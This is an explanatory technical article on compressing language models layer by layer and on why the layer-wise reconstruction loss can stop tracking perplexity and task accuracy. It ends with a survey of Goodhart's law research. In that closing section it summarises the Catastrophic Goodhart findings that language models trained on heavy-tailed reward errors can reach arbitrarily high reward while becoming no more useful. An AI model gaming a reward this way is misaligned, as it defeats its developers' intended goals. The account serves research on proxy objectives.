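# When a layer-by-layer training loss stops tracking the performance of a compressed language model

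## Compressing a language model piece by piece, and how the result is judged

Model compression means making a trained neural network smaller, or reducing the computation it needs, while changing its behaviour as little as possible. Large language models are compressed mainly to save memory. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At 3 bits per parameter, Meta's OPT-175B, a model of the same size, takes up about 63 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor instead of five.

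Many methods that work at this scale compress the model one piece at a time. They take a layer, or a small group of layers, and look for a version that needs less memory or compute but whose output on some sample text stays close to the original's. The remaining mismatch is the local loss. Users, however, want the whole model to predict text and do tasks about as well as before.

### The parts of a transformer

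A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every text. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular text.

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a model that turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, and converts the final vectors into next-token scores. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back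 to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything added before that point. An error that one block adds stays in the stream and reaches all later blocks, unless a later one happens to cancel it.

Most of the arithmetic in a block is multiplication by weight matrices. These matrices hold around 99% of all parameters in Meta's LLaMA models (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*), so compression methods concentrate on them.

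### Three ways to shrink a matrix

Quantization rounds each weight to a coarse grid so that it needs fewer bits. The basic scheme, described in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), divides each weight by a step size, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and clips that integer to the range the available bits allow. With a step of 0.1 and 4 bits (integers from −8 to 7), a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A weight of 0.93 would round to the integer 9, which is out of range, so it is clipped to 7 and becomes 0.7. A larger step would avoid the clipping but round every other weight more coarsely. Some schemes also quantize activations, but the methods below do not.

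Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. At 50% sparsity, the row (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02) might become (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0).

Low-rank factorisation replaces one matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a 4,096 × 512 matrix and a 512 × 4,096 matrix together have about 4.2 million. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components, each with a size called its singular value. One can then keep the large components and drop the small ones.

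### Measuring the whole model

Perplexity and KL divergence are two common measures of end-to-end performance in this literature. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. KL divergence measures how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. At each position, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's. These sums are then averaged over positions.

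Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and at some position the original model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the compressed model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first token is the correct one, perplexity at this position is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 for the original and 1/0.5 = 2 for the compressed model. The KL divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085.

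Now suppose the text continues with the second token instead. The original's perplexity is 5 and the compressed model's is 3.33, so compression seems to have helped. The KL divergence is still 0.085, because it measures how far the compressed model's predictions are from the original's, not how well they fit the text. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) class perplexity as a capability metric and KL divergence as a distance metric.

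Zero-shot task accuracy, also a capability metric, is the share of questions a model answers correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on the task. On multiple-choice questions, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. Random guessing would get some of these right, so Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, subtract the chance score before comparing models. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 60% to 50%, the compressed model has kept (50 − 25)/(60 − 25), or about 71%, of the original's above-chance accuracy. Accuracy on a single task is also noisy. When Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, set two of every four consecutive weights in OPT-175B to zero, its score on the word-prediction task LAMBADA rose from 75.6% to 80.9%, though its average over five tasks fell from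 70.3% to 69.1%.

### The layer-wise objective

Let W be one weight matrix of the original model. Run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model, and collect the inputs that arrive at W in a matrix X, with one column per token. The layer's output is then WX, and a compressed matrix V in the same place would give VX. The layer-wise objective is to

minimise ‖WX − VX‖² over every V of the allowed form,

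where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. "Of the allowed form" means on the quantization grid, or with enough zeros, or of low enough rank. Without that restriction V = W would win with a loss of zero.

Keeping V close to W without taking X into account works badly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, removed 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B by low-rank factorisation. Plain singular value decomposition, which uses only W, raised perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, from 7.34 to 18,800. Their own version, which rescales W by the statistics of the calibration inputs before dropping components, raised it to 15.84. The inputs matter this much because their features differ so much in size. Sun and colleagues note that a few activation features in large models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so even a small weight on such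 a feature can have a large effect on the output.

The alternative to compressing a model piece by piece is end-to-end training, which computes a loss at the compressed model's final output and passes gradients back through all layers. This requires memory for the whole model and its gradients, and usually a lot of computing time. With the layer-wise objective, Frantar and colleagues needed only one transformer block in the processor's memory at a time. They also needed only 128 segments of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens of generic web text.

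The loss is also mathematically convenient. It is quadratic in V, and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the loss's curvature) is 2XXᵀ for every row of W. In pruning, choosing the zeros and the remaining weights jointly is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, but once the positions of the zeros are fixed, each row becomes an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. In low-rank factorisation, Wang and colleagues show that after their rescaling the squared loss equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, so the best components to drop are those with the smallest singular values.

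### Round-to-nearest, GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda

Round-to-nearest, the baseline for quantization, moves each weight independently to the closest grid point and needs no calibration data. GPTQ, by Frantar and colleagues, uses the fact that errors in different weights can cancel in the output. It rounds weights one at a time, after each one adjusting the unrounded weights in the same row to undo as much of the output error as possible.

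The effect shows up even in a row with two weights. Suppose both weights are 0.4 and must be rounded to whole numbers. Suppose also that, over the calibration tokens, each of the two inputs has a mean square of 1 and their average product is 0.9, so they mostly rise and fall together. Round-to-nearest gives (0, 0), with a mean squared output error of 0.608. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, which lowers it by 0.4. Because the inputs are so similar, it compensates by adding 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second weight, which becomes 0.76 and rounds to 1. The result, (0, 1), has an output error of 0.088, about a seventh of the round-to-nearest error, even though the second weight is further from its original value.

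The rule has the same form for longer rows. If weight w_q rounds to ŵ_q, the unrounded weights change by −(w_q − ŵ_q)/[H⁻¹]_qq times the matching entries in column q of H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian restricted to the weights not yet rounded. Earlier methods also used this rule, but they chose the rounding order separately for each row, so they had to update the inverse separately for each row too. Frantar and colleagues found that one fixed order for all rows works almost as well and lets every row share the same inverses. Compressing the 175-billion-parameter model then took about four hours on one processor.

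GPTQ preserved performance much better than round-to-nearest. On the WikiText2 test text, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.34 before compression. At 4 bits, perplexity rose to 10.54 with round-to-nearest and 8.37 with GPTQ. At 3 bits, it rose to about 7,300 with round-to-nearest and 8.68 with GPTQ. Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B kept 92.5% of its above-chance accuracy at 4 bits with round-to-nearest and 97.4% with GPTQ. At 3 bits, the figures were 37.9% and 83.3%.

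SparseGPT applies the same procedure to pruning. It sets weights to zero instead of rounding them to grid points, and removing weight w_m adds w_m²/[H⁻¹]_mm to the output error after the other weights are adjusted to compensate. In the two-weight example, removing the first weight adds an error of 0.16 if the second is left alone, but only 0.03 if the second is raised from 0.4 to 0.76. The algorithm works through a matrix in groups of 128 columns, removes the weights in each group that add the least error, and adjusts the later columns to compensate. Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights in OPT-175B's matrices this way, and its WikiText2 perplexity went from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement that they think is specific to that dataset. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, gave a perplexity of about 43,000.

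Wanda (Sun et al.) scores each weight by its absolute size times the norm of its input over the calibration data, then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row without adjusting the rest. SparseGPT does far more work to reduce the local loss, but the resulting models are about equally good. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B averaged 54.2% on seven zero-shot tasks with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT, against 60.0% for the original. On LLaMA-13B, Wanda scored slightly higher than SparseGPT. Extra effort on the local objective therefore does not always seem to produce a better model, at least by this measure.

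### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers on compression use "error" for several different things, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from sliding between them.

| Quantity | Text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Local loss | Calibration data | Output of one original piece and of its compressed version |
| Held-out local loss | Text not used for the fitting | The same |
| Accumulated error | Either | Activations at some depth, with the compressed model running on its own inputs |
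| End-to-end performance | Test text or task questions | Final probabilities or answers |

The gap between local loss and held-out local loss is the gap between training and test error. A method can overfit a small calibration sample, and the only way to detect this is to measure the loss on new text.

Accumulated error can be large even when every local loss after the first layer is zero. Suppose a model has two layers that each multiply their input by 2, and compression changes the first so that it multiplies by 1.8. For an input of 1, the original model outputs 4 and the compressed one outputs 3.6. The second layer is unchanged, so its local loss is zero for any input, but the final output is still off by 0.4. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, traces this to methods treating each layer separately, which allows errors from early layers to reach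 later ones through their inputs.

Matrix-local error is the output error of one compressed matrix when it receives the original model's inputs. It can differ from the local loss. GPTQ, for example, takes the inputs for each block from the part of the model it has already quantized, and uses them for both the original and the compressed matrix. When Zhou and colleagues separated newly made error from inherited error in Qwen3 models at 3 bits, inherited error dominated in the early, middle and late thirds of the network.

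The local loss is thus a proxy for end-to-end performance. Decoupling is the point in optimisation after which further reductions in the local loss on the calibration data no longer improve the whole model, or start to make it worse. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) reports a case in which fitting the calibration data more closely lowered the local loss but raised perplexity. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs*, Xu, Sharify and colleagues (2024) compared GPTQ with plain rounding. They found that GPTQ always reduced the layer-wise error, as it is designed to, but that in some cases the finished model predicted text worse than the rounded one.

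## Why matching each layer's output should preserve the whole model

If every compressed layer gave exactly the original output for every input, the compressed model would behave like the original. Real compression only approximates those outputs, so the question is whether halving a layer's squared output error also cuts the damage to the model's predictions by about half.

Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) argued in *Up or Down?* that matching each layer's output should roughly preserve the whole model. They started from the loss of a whole network and simplified it until only the layer-wise squared error remained. Their experiments were on image networks, but the argument also applies to language models, and Shabanovi, Wiest and colleagues (2024) restate it for that setting in *Interactions Across Blocks in Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models*. Each simplification relies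 on an assumption, and the assumptions fail in different ways.

### Expanding the loss around the original weights

Let L(w) be the model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity. Here w is a single long vector of all the model's weights, and compression changes it by Δw. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the effect on the loss:

L(w + Δw) − L(w) ≈ gᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw.

The gradient g contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H has one entry for every pair of weights. H is computed from the model's loss, whereas GPTQ's Hessian, 2XXᵀ, is computed from the local loss. The rest of the derivation goes from H to 2XXᵀ.

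The expansion assumes that Δw is small. The first term it leaves out is cubic, which grows faster than the quadratic term. If the cubic term is a tenth of the quadratic term at some error size, it is half the quadratic term when all errors are five times larger. Once the omitted terms matter, the formula can give the wrong amount of damage and the wrong ranking of two candidates. This is a real danger at very low bit-widths.

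### Dropping the gradient

Training pushes the weights towards a minimum of the loss, where the gradient g is zero. If the model has converged, the first-order term gᵀΔw is zero and only the second-order term ½ ΔwᵀHΔw remains.

However, the gradient depends on the text. A model that has converged on its whole training mixture will usually still have a non-zero gradient on Python code alone, or on encyclopedia articles alone. The loss on that text then includes a gradient term, which is proportional to the errors rather than their squares and can be negative. Two candidates with the same squared error can therefore move the loss in opposite directions. Making the errors smaller does not solve this problem, because halving them all quarters the quadratic term but only halves the gradient term.

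SparseGPT slightly improved OPT-175B's performance on WikiText2, which hints at this. At a true minimum the quadratic term is never negative, so it cannot produce an improvement. Either the gradient on WikiText2 was not zero or the higher-order terms mattered.

The convergence assumption is unnecessary if the goal is a low KL divergence from the original model. As *QAM-W* (2026) points out, KL divergence is at its minimum when the two models' predictions agree, so its slope there is zero however well the original was trained. To second order, the divergence at one token position is half the variance of the changes in log-probability, with the original probabilities as weights. For the earlier three-token example, this gives 0.076, close to the exact 0.085.

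### Treating the layers as independent

The Hessian still links every weight to every other weight. The next simplification sets to zero all entries that link weights in different layers, which makes the matrix block-diagonal. The loss increase is then a sum with one term per layer, so each layer can be compressed independently.

An example from Nagel and colleagues shows the effect of off-diagonal Hessian entries. Suppose two weights have errors a and b, and the Hessian is 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The damage is then proportional to a² + b² + ab, so errors of 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.48, while errors of 0.4 and −0.4 give only 0.16. The derivation keeps these interactions within a layer, and GPTQ uses them when it adjusts one weight to compensate for another. If the two weights are in different layers, the derivation drops the interaction, and both pairs of errors give 0.32.

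When this assumption is false, errors that each look acceptable can reinforce one another through the network. A method can also needlessly remove an error that a later layer would have cancelled. Shabanovi and colleagues tested the assumption by training neighbouring blocks together, and found that this helped some models but not others.

### Replacing the curvature of the outputs

Even one layer's share of the Hessian is far too big to store. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it has about 280 trillion entries. Fortunately it has a simple structure. Let x be the layer's input for one token and let e = (V − W)x be the error that compression causes in its output. The second derivative of the loss for two weights is the product of the two inputs they multiply, times the second derivative of the loss for the two outputs they feed. Summing over all pairs of weights gives a loss increase of

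½ eᵀCe,

averaged over tokens, where C holds the second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to this layer's outputs. In a language model this formula also treats each token position separately, although attention lets an error at one position affect predictions at later ones.

The matrix C describes how errors in this layer's output affect the loss through the rest of the model. Computing it requires passing second derivatives back through all later layers, which layer-wise compression is meant to avoid. The last simplification therefore replaces C with c·I, a constant times the identity matrix, with the same constant for every token. The loss increase becomes (c/2)‖e‖², which sums to (c/2)‖WX − VX‖² over the calibration tokens. The constant doesn't affect which V is best, so dropping it leaves the layer-wise objective, ‖WX − VX‖².

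The replacement assumes that errors in different outputs do not interact, and that an error is equally harmful at every token and in every output. None of these assumptions is exactly true. The model's final scores give a simple example of how tokens differ. If the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them probability p, the curvature with respect to the difference in their scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%, so the same small error does about 25 times as much damage in the first case. C also varies from token to token in hidden layers, and methods that restore the curvature, such as the one in *Align, Then Correct* (2026), average it over the calibration data.

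Nagel and colleagues allow each output its own constant, because each row of a weight matrix feeds exactly one output. When a method rounds every row separately, the constant multiplies that row's whole loss and leaves its solution unchanged. The constants matter when a method trades error in one output against error in another. Low-rank factorisation does this because all rows share the same thin matrices. Comparing two finished layers by their total squared error also trades error between outputs.

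### A lower local loss that does more damage

Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the true curvature is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. Two candidates are available, but we cannot combine the first output of one with the second output of the other.

| | Output errors | Local loss | True loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | ½(100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.25) = 0.625 |
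| Candidate B | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 | ½(100 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01) = 4.505 |

Minimising the local loss selects B, which does about seven times as much damage. This happens even though the loss is exactly quadratic, the gradient is zero, there is only one layer and the errors are known precisely. More calibration data would not help.

If B has the lower local loss, its true damage is at most A's damage times the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100 in this example. The true damage is also never more than half the largest curvature times the local loss, so a local loss near zero guarantees little damage, and driving it to zero would preserve the layer's contribution to the model. But every practical compression leaves some error, so the local loss can still rank candidates wrongly.

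Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BARQ*, a paper on quantization with shared codebooks, work out when a lower local error is certain to mean a lower model loss. Let D be a quadratic measure of the compression error, scaled so that ½D is the predicted loss increase, and let η be the gap between that prediction and the actual increase. If D falls by m between an old and a new version of the model, the model's loss is certain to fall when

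m > 2(η_old + η_new).

Cui and colleagues also bound η by the sum of three terms: the size of the gradient term, half the size of the error from using the wrong curvature, and a cubic remainder. The second term covers the effects of output curvature and interactions between layers. They note that small errors control the cubic remainder but do not by themselves remove the other two terms.

In the two-output example, with the constant c set to 1, moving from A to B lowers D by 0.16. The predictions are off by 0.495 for A and 4.455 for B, so D would have to fall by more than 9.9 to guarantee an improvement. The condition is hard to use in practice because finding η directly requires measuring the actual change in the model's loss, and anyone who has measured that can compare the losses instead.

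### The early evidence from AdaRound

Nagel and colleagues used the derivation to build AdaRound, a method that learns whether to round each weight up or down. They first checked the argument on ResNet-18, an image classifier that labels 69.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. They rounded the weights of its first layer to 4 bits in 100 random ways and left the other layers unchanged. Round-to-nearest gave 52.29% accuracy. The random roundings averaged 52.06%, but 48 of them beat round-to-nearest, and the best reached 63.06%. They then plotted each rounding's second-order cost ΔwᵀHΔw against its accuracy and found a clear correlation.

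This plot supports using the Taylor expansion and dropping its gradient term, at least for one layer of one network. It cannot support layer independence, because only one layer had errors. It also doesn't test the assumption of constant output curvature, because the plotted objective used the layer's actual Hessian.

In a separate experiment, Nagel and colleagues tested the assumption of constant curvature by searching for the best rounding of the first layer under each objective. Accuracy was 68.62% with the Hessian-based objective and 69.39% with plain squared output error, so discarding the curvature did no harm and may have helped. The reason is unclear, but second derivatives estimated from a limited sample may be noisy enough to cancel their advantage. The test was also an easy one. Each row is rounded separately, so it does not matter if some outputs affect the loss more than others.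 The Hessian-based objective took too much computation to use on the whole network, where searching with squared error raised accuracy from 23.99% with round-to-nearest to 65.83%.

### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, connect layer errors to the perplexity of a language model directly. For each layer l they define a relative squared weight error,

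t_l² = E‖Ŵ_l − W_l‖² / ‖W_l‖²,

where W_l is the original matrix, Ŵ_l is the compressed one, and E averages over any randomness in the compression. The theorem states that, for small enough errors,

E[PPL(Ŵ)] ≈ PPL(W) + Σ_l α_l t_l².

Each α_l is a constant that depends on the layer but not on the compression method. So perplexity rises by a weighted sum of the layers' squared errors. The theorem has three assumptions:

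- The original weights are a local minimum of perplexity. Compression that is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero, does not need this.
- Perplexity is three times continuously differentiable near the original weights.
- After rescaling by the size of each layer's weights, the Hessian of perplexity is approximately diagonal, with a single positive value per layer.

The requirement on the Hessian is stronger than any assumption in the derivation above. It rules out interactions within a layer as well as between layers, and it requires all weights in a layer to be equally important.

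Malinovskii and colleagues looked for this diagonal structure in OPT-125M, a small model from the same family as OPT-175B. Computing the full Hessian was infeasible even for this model, so they computed it for small samples of weights and found that the diagonal entries dominated. They then tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, comparing predicted and measured perplexity at 2 to 8 bits. The predictions were good from about 3 to 8 bits but diverged from the measurements below 3. Jokar's survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) therefore lists the theorem as a result for medium bit-widths.

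Because the constants α_l differ between layers, a compressed model can have a larger total error and still have lower perplexity. Suppose two layers have constants of 20 and 5, and each has a squared error of 0.01. Perplexity rises by 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. If the first layer gets more bits and the second gets fewer, so that the errors become 0.005 and 0.02, the total error increases from 0.02 to 0.025, but perplexity rises by only 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

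Malinovskii and colleagues estimated each layer's constant by adding random noise to its weights at 15 strengths, then chose the number of bits for each layer to minimise the weighted sum. At an average of 3.25 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B had a WikiText2 perplexity of 6.39 with bits chosen this way, compared with 7.11 when every layer got the same number of bits. The original model had a perplexity of 5.61.

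The theorem concerns errors in the weights, while the local loss measures errors in the outputs, so the theorem does not prove that the layer-wise objective works. Malinovskii and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to data-aware objectives such as GPTQ's. The two measures can disagree badly. In Wang and colleagues' low-rank experiment on LLaMA-7B, the version whose weights stayed closer to the originals was by far the worse model. The errors in that experiment may have been too large for the theorem to apply, but the assumption that all weights in a layer matter equally also looks doubtful for such a model. If one input feature is 100 times larger than another, the curvature for the weights that multiply it is about 10,000 times larger, other things being equal. Malinovskii and colleagues' method applies a random rotation before it rounds the weights, which probably makes its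 errors more like evenly spread noise. For that kind of noise, the total size of the error is a much better guide to the damage.

### How well the local loss ranks layers and settings

If layers differ in their constants, raw error should be a poor guide to which layer is most sensitive. *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) tests this by quantizing one attention matrix at a time to 3 bits with round-to-nearest, keeping everything else at full precision, and recording the rise in perplexity. It then compares matrices of the same type, such as all the value matrices of one model. Reconstruction error explained less than 10% of the variation in perplexity in 27 of 36 combinations of model and matrix type, and more than 50% in only one. This result is consistent with the linearity theorem, which multiplies each error by its layer's constant,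 but it means the errors alone cannot show which matrices need more bits.

Comparing two settings for the whole model should be easier, because each layer's constant is the same under both. Lee, Shin and colleagues made such comparisons in *Any-Rate* (November 2026) while designing a quantization format that stores several precisions in one file. Encoding a complete model and measuring its perplexity takes hours, so they used a local loss, the matrix-local error, to choose between designs and then checked the choice on fully encoded models. All the comparisons were on one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, whose perplexity before compression is 8.03.

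The table shows five layouts for the stored bits. U stands for a plane that stores one bit per weight, and H for a coded plane that needs half a bit per weight. The local loss is an average over 252 matrices, relative to the loss for UHHHHHH, the layout Lee and colleagues chose.

| Layout | Local loss at 2 bits | Perplexity at 2 bits | Local loss at 4 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
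| UHHHHU | 0.96 | 15.08 | 1.13 | 8.53 |
| UHHHHHH | 1.00 | 15.41 | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| UUUU | 1.51 | 78.46 | 1.74 | 9.25 |
| UUHHHH | 1.61 | 123.38 | 1.07 | 8.57 |
| HHHHHHU | 4.53 | above 1,000 | 6.38 | 17.96 |

The two measures rank the layouts identically except at 4 bits, where UUHHHH has a lower local loss than UHHHHU but a perplexity 0.04 higher. Lee and colleagues conclude that the local loss can distinguish settings that differ substantially but not close ones, and that it does not predict perplexity exactly. They point out that it omits the accumulation of errors across layers and the nonlinear operations between them.

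Whether the increase in perplexity is proportional to the local loss depends on the bit-width. At 4, 6 and 8 bits, the chosen layout's local loss is 0.422%, 0.131% and 0.035% of the original output's squared size, and its perplexity is 0.42, 0.16 and 0.04 above the original model's. The loss and the perplexity increase fall nearly in proportion, as expected from the second-order argument for small errors. At 2 bits they are no longer proportional. UUUU has about one and a half times the local loss of UHHHHHH, but about five times its perplexity.

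## When lowering a proxy loss stops helping the goal

A compression method usually changes the weights repeatedly to reduce the local loss, rather than just using that loss to rank finished models. Each change may or may not improve the whole model. A proxy loss can track the whole model's performance for most of a run and then stop tracking it, even though the definition of the loss never changes.

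### When the gradients stop agreeing

Let p be the gradient of the proxy loss at the current weights, and let g be the gradient of the goal loss. A gradient-descent step of size s on the proxy changes the weights by −s·p. To first order, this changes the goal loss by −s(p·g), where the inner product p·g is the sum of the products of matching entries. A small step therefore lowers the goal loss only when p·g is positive, meaning the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees.

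*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses this condition to decide when an auxiliary loss helps a network learn its main task. In its simplest example, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ increases. At θ = 5, lowering the auxiliary loss moves θ towards 0 and away from 10, which raises the main loss.

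With two weights, the change can happen partway along a straight path. Suppose the proxy is lowest at (1, 1), the goal is lowest at (1, 0), and each loss is half the squared distance to its own optimum. Gradient descent on the proxy from (0, 0) follows the diagonal:

| Position | Proxy loss | Goal loss | Inner product of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5625 | 0.3125 | 0.375 |
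| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | −0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both losses improve when the first weight moves towards 1. The goal loss is lowest with the second weight at 0, but lowering the proxy loss moves that weight towards 1 too. Early on, the gain from the first weight outweighs the harm from the second. Halfway along, the gradients are (−0.5, −0.5) for the proxy and (−0.5, 0.5) for the goal. These are perpendicular, and decoupling happens at this point. The goal loss then rises back to its starting value. The proxy loss falls smoothly throughout, so its curve doesn't show when the goal loss starts to rise.

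Different optima do not always cause decoupling. If the same run starts at (0, 2), the goal loss falls throughout, from 2.5 to 0.5. Step size also matters. From (0, 0), one step of size 1 lands on (1, 1) and leaves the goal loss unchanged, although the inner product at the start was positive. Du and colleagues also warn that the condition is local, so a negative inner product at one step does not mean that the main loss will end up worse.

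Lowering a proxy loss can also fail to help when each part of a network has its own loss. *Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation* (2024) analyses networks trained this way from scratch. If the gradient of a local loss is far from the gradient of the last layer's loss, a local update is not guaranteed to lower the last layer's loss, and the differences accumulate during training. Compression starts from a model that already works, so its updates are smaller, but they also aren't guaranteed to lower the final loss.

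*C-PTQ* (2026), a paper on quantizing models that process both images and text, provides some direct evidence of a mismatch in compressed models. It compares each channel's quantization error with the gradient of a fine-tuning loss and finds that some channels with small errors have large gradients. The local loss gives little weight to these channels, although the final loss is sensitive to them. However, this comparison concerns the sizes of the gradients and does not establish that their inner product is negative.

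### Goodhart's law and the tails of the discrepancy

Researchers also study proxies without considering the path, by examining what happens when someone picks candidates for their high proxy scores. This work starts from Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

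*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and two seem relevant to compression. In the regressional kind, a candidate's very high proxy score is probably partly due to error, so its goal score tends to be less extreme. In the extremal kind, strong optimisation reaches candidates unlike any for which the proxy and goal were known to agree.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into mathematics by writing

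M = G + ξ,

where M is the proxy score, G is the goal score and ξ is the discrepancy. Higher scores are better, so a loss enters with its sign reversed. They draw candidates at random, keep the fraction α with the highest M, and let α shrink towards zero. They then ask whether M and G are still correlated among the candidates that remain. In most of their theorems, ξ is independent of G.

The answer depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly large discrepancies become rare. Suppose first that G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that ξ has an exponential distribution. Stricter selection initially raises the average G of the selected candidates. Once the threshold for M is above 1, raising it further removes the same proportion of candidates at every level of G, so the average stays the same. If ξ averages 0.1, the average G levels off at about 0.90.

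Heavier tails can make further selection harmful. Suppose the chance that ξ exceeds x falls only as 1/x³. With a threshold of 1.5, a candidate with G = 1 needs a discrepancy of 0.5 to pass, while a candidate with G = 0 needs 1.5, so the better candidate is 27 times as likely to pass. With a threshold of 3 it is 3.4 times as likely, and with a threshold of 30 only 1.1 times. As the threshold increases, the average goal among candidates that pass therefore rises at first, then falls back toward its value without selection.

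In this case, the correlation between proxy score and true quality also turns negative among the selected candidates. A worse candidate needs a larger discrepancy to be selected, and with this kind of tail, discrepancies that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by more. The worst selected candidates therefore have the highest proxy scores on average.

A high overall correlation offers little protection against this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with such tails, selection can become counterproductive once the selected fraction α is below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation over all candidates. For a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is about the top 14%. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the threshold can be much smaller, and in one of their simulations it was about the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, the correlation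 among selected candidates approaches 1 as selection tightens.

The outcome can be far worse when the discrepancy ξ depends on the goal G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit, even though ξ has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G. The tails of ξ are heaviest where G is worst, so the highest proxy scores come from terrible candidates.

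Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a similar dependence on tails in language models trained on a learned reward. Such training usually penalizes KL divergence from the starting model. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some models can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, weakening the penalty can raise that utility without limit, provided it has no upper bound. In samples from two open reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of the true utility.

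### Losing correlation without losing progress

A proxy can become uncorrelated with the goal while selection on it still improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, therefore define four cases that take the average goal into account:

| Case | Correlation among selected candidates | Average goal as selection tightens |
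|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The 2024 paper uses "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so its labels do not match those in the 2025 paper. The heavy-tailed example above, in which the average goal returns to its unselected level, is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 definition.

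The benign case occurs when G and ξ are jointly Gaussian, both with mean zero. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, for candidates with M above a high threshold m,

average G ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

correlation of G and M ≈ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²)).

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the average goal is about 0.8m and the correlation is about 2.24/m. Raising the threshold m from 10 to 20 doubles the average goal from 8 to 16 and halves the correlation from 0.22 to 0.11.

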